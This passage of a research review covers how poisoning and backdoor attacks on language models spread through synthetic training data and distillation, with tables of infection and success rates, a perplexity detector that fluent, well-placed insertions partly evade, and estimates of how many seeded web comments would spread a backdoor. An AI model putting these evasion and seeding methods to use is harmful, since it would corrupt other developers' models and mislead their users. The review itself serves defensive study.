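Most versions of this attack had infection rates of about 20% to 88%, or 10 to 44 times the poison's original share. A clean generator can raise the poison's share only by expanding poisoned seeds more than clean ones, but a generator that adds planted text to most of its answers is not limited in this way.

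The attack did not always work. The paper's tables include four infection rates between 0.16% and 1.30%, although its text states that every version had a rate much higher than 2%. All four came from simple choices of where to put the planted text. Another version, which used more fluent wording, reached 14.48% for the false value of e.

For backdoors, the planted text described the trigger and the response, much like the declarations that Hu and colleagues used. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate on the upstream model, followed by the infection rate, both averaged over the five backdoors.

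| Planted behaviour | Ordinary poisoning | Inside ordinary answers | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 86.5% / 0.04% | 89.5% / 53.8% | 82.6% / 44.4% |
| Replying negatively | 83.5% / 0.18% | 48.2% / 60.3% | 93.9% / 64.5% |
| Refusing to help | 89.7% / 0.13% | 45.9% / 54.1% | 93.4% / 61.2% |

For two of the three behaviours, the attack spread much better but worked only about half as well on the upstream model. A likely reason is that every poisoned example now taught the model to mention the backdoor, and none showed it in use. When Liang and colleagues split the poison evenly between the two kinds of example, the upstream success rate recovered and the infection rate stayed high.

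The attacks without a trigger followed no single pattern. Success with the opinion of Donald Trump fell from 100% when the poison was in answers to questions to between 27% and 78% in the new attack. The claim about OpenAI had hardly worked before (at most 5.3%), but it succeeded at least 63% of the time in every version of the new attack except one. These rates are rough because the published percentages match test sets of only 41 and 19 questions.

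### Results for the next model

According to the abstract of *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, the attack raises success rates on downstream models to about the level of the poisoned upstream model. The tables in the main results report only upstream success and infection rates, so they don't show this increase.

The evidence is a graph in an appendix, and the accompanying text gives no figures. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned a series of models, each on data written by the one before, and followed the attack over five generations. Ordinary poison lost much of its effect after the first generation, while poison planted inside ordinary answers kept its effect and sometimes became stronger. In a footnote, they warn that the half-and-half mixture, which did best upstream, may not have a high success rate downstream.

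High infection rates don't guarantee a strong downstream effect, because an infected answer can contradict the claim it contains. In one printed example, the model gives the false value of e and then points out that this is the value of pi. Other answers mention that people think badly of Donald Trump, then advise respect for different opinions. A downstream model might learn little from such answers, or even learn the correction.

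### Detecting the insertions

A sentence about a politician is hard to predict in the middle of a travel itinerary, so it should cause a sudden jump in perplexity. Liang and colleagues built a detector that averages perplexity over a few neighbouring tokens and flags a training example if the average rises above a threshold. The table shows how often it flagged poisoned examples (recall) and clean ones.

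| Examples | Flagged, averaging over 3 tokens | Flagged, averaging over 7 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 13.6% | 4.8% |
| Poisoned, random position | 87.2% | 40.8% |
| Poisoned, chosen position | 45.6% | 19.6% |
| Poisoned, chosen position and fluent wording | 29.2% | 11.6% |

Recall fell from 87.2% to 29.2% in all. Most of that drop came from choosing a better position, and fluent wording accounted for the last 16 points. In one comparison, fluent wording also hurt the adversary by reducing the infection rate for the opinion of Donald Trump from 57.9% to 23.0%, although the rate for the claim about OpenAI hardly changed.

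False alarms make the detector less useful than its recall suggests. Suppose a developer runs it on 10,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned with fluent text. At the rates for three tokens, it would flag 58 poisoned examples and 1,333 clean ones, so only about 4% of the flagged examples would be poisoned. Discarding everything flagged would remove nearly 14% of the data and leave 142 poisoned examples.

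The planted text may be easier to detect in the generator's output. Each claim had only three wordings, and the infection rate counts answers that contain the planted text itself. If half of a dataset's answers include one of three odd sentences, a simple search for repeated sentences should find them, and so should a person who reads 20 answers. To avoid detection, an adversary would have to accept a lower infection rate or vary the wording, and Liang and colleagues did not test how well varied wording spreads.

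### When the questions match the poison

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of this attack, but several studies have measured what a student model learns from a poisoned teacher. Their results mostly support the idea that poison spreads to the student when the questions prompt the teacher to reproduce it.

Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, planted advertisements for Gibble, a fictional company. The adversary is someone like a contractor who helps write a teacher model's instruction data. They don't know the exact questions the student's developer will use, but can sample questions of the same kind.

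The teacher was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model fine-tuned on 10,000 examples. A 2-billion-parameter student then trained on the teacher's answers to 5,000 questions. The adversary poisoned 25 examples of a single task, summarising product reviews, in one attack and 50 examples from a range of tasks in the other. The table shows how often each model's answers contained an advertisement, averaged over three runs.

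| Attack | Test questions | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task, 25 examples | Same task | 69.4% | 76.9% |
| One task, 25 examples | Other tasks | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Many tasks, 50 examples | Tasks in the student's training | 69.2% | 73.6% |
| Many tasks, 50 examples | Tasks new to both models | 5.6% | 33.4% |

Chaudhari and colleagues describe this as amplification, but the first and third rows are weak evidence for it, because the differences are no larger than the variation between runs. The last row shows a much clearer increase, probably because poisoned examples made up a larger share of the student's training data than of the teacher's. Advertisements were in 0.5% of the teacher's examples. If the teacher also added them to 69.2% of its answers during data generation, the student trained on about 3,460 answers with advertisements. A model trained mostly on examples with advertisements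 is more likely to include them in any answer.

These downstream figures, which Liang and colleagues' tables lack, show that a student model can learn a planted recommendation from a poisoned teacher's text. Perplexity filters, bias detectors and language models used as judges also failed to detect the Gibble advertisements, which had little effect on benchmark scores.

Backdoors spread much less when the developer's questions don't contain the trigger. De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, trained students from six backdoored Llama 2 models, using the questions in Alpaca. The teachers complied with 10% to 93% of harmful requests that contained the trigger, but the students complied with at most 5.7%. The trigger words appeared in only about 1% of Alpaca's questions.

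De Muri and colleagues then built a trigger from several common words that often appear separately but rarely together. With this trigger, the attack success rate on students reached about 60%, although students of a clean teacher already complied with about 10% of harmful requests. The adversary has to guess which dataset the developer will use, or at least find one with similar vocabulary. These students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token as well as its text. The teacher's answers rarely show the planted behaviour, so a developer who stores only the text would probably lose most of the signal.

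Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, put the trigger, a rare string, into some of the questions. They assumed a developer who collects some questions from sources that an attacker can influence. Their teachers refused to help when a question contained the trigger, and each teacher answered 3,000 questions to train a smaller student. To check that students had learned the trigger rather than to refuse any question with an odd string, they subtracted the refusal rate for six similar strings from the rate for the real one.

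When none of the questions contained the trigger, this difference was less than half a percentage point in all three model families. For Qwen students, with the trigger at the end of the question, the difference was 0.8 points with 60 triggered questions and 51.3 points with 150. Sumit and colleagues kept the total number of questions at 3,000, so we can't tell from the results whether the number of triggered questions or their share caused the increase.

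The 150 triggered examples could also plant the backdoor without a backdoored teacher. Llama and Gemma students learned it almost as well when Sumit and colleagues kept the refusals but replaced the teacher's ordinary answers with human-written ones. An adversary who controls both questions and answers can therefore plant this backdoor directly, and checking the generator would not prevent it.

Even fewer triggered questions may be enough if a developer trains on them repeatedly. *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (Luo, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studied a method in which the student writes the answers and the teacher only scores them, token by token. When teacher and student were the same size, 30 triggered questions among about 1,000 clean ones gave attack success rates of roughly 67% and 50% for two model sizes. With larger teachers, the same share had almost no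 effect at first, but after 16 passes through the data the success rate for one such pair rose to about 81%. The students also became safer on requests without the trigger, so an ordinary safety test would have shown an improvement.

*Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025) describes a similar problem for images, in which a compromised generator adds a trigger to pictures of one category and those pictures then enter another model's training data. A user who needs pictures of every category will request the poisoned category without any help from the adversary.

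### Whether an adversary can influence the questions

Liang and colleagues assume that the developer takes questions from public datasets, real users and paid contributors, and that the adversary controls none of them. This may not hold for pipelines that use web pages as seeds, because an adversary could plant text in the data that trains the generator and later in pages that the generator will process. None of these studies used web pages as seeds, so this is an inference from separate results.

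For a claim like the Halvorn recommendation, the second step would be easy. The seed pages would only have to mention indoor paint, without naming a brand, so there would be no reason to filter them out. An adversary could even skip this step by choosing a subject that many pages already cover.

Whether a generator repeats what it learned from planted text also depends on the type of pipeline. Liang and colleagues tested a generator that answers questions, which leaves plenty of room to draw on its training. A faithful paraphrase leaves less, so a generator that learned to favor Halvorn may still rewrite a page about ventilation without mentioning paint brands. It has more room to add a recommendation if it turns the page into a tutorial or a list of frequently asked questions.

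To spread a backdoor, the adversary would need pages that contain the trigger. If 150 such pages were enough, and they passed extraction and filtering at the same rate as the comments in Graf and colleagues' simulation, the adversary would have to post about 3,800 comments. This estimate is optimistic for the adversary, because 150 questions were 5% of a very small dataset, and the same number might have no effect in a dataset of millions.

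A pipeline that stores each question with its answer would preserve the link between the trigger and the planted behaviour. A rewriting pipeline keeps only the output, so the generator might show the planted behaviour in a rewrite that no longer contains the trigger. A downstream model could then learn to show the behaviour without the trigger, which would make the behaviour easier for testers to notice.

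Comments on web pages also resemble the poison that spread best in Liang and colleagues' experiments, because an adversary can post the same claim under articles on many unrelated subjects. A model trained on those pages might learn to add the claim to other text. However, Liang and colleagues poisoned 2% of a small fine-tuning set, and nobody has tested whether a much smaller share of poison in pre-training would spread the same way.
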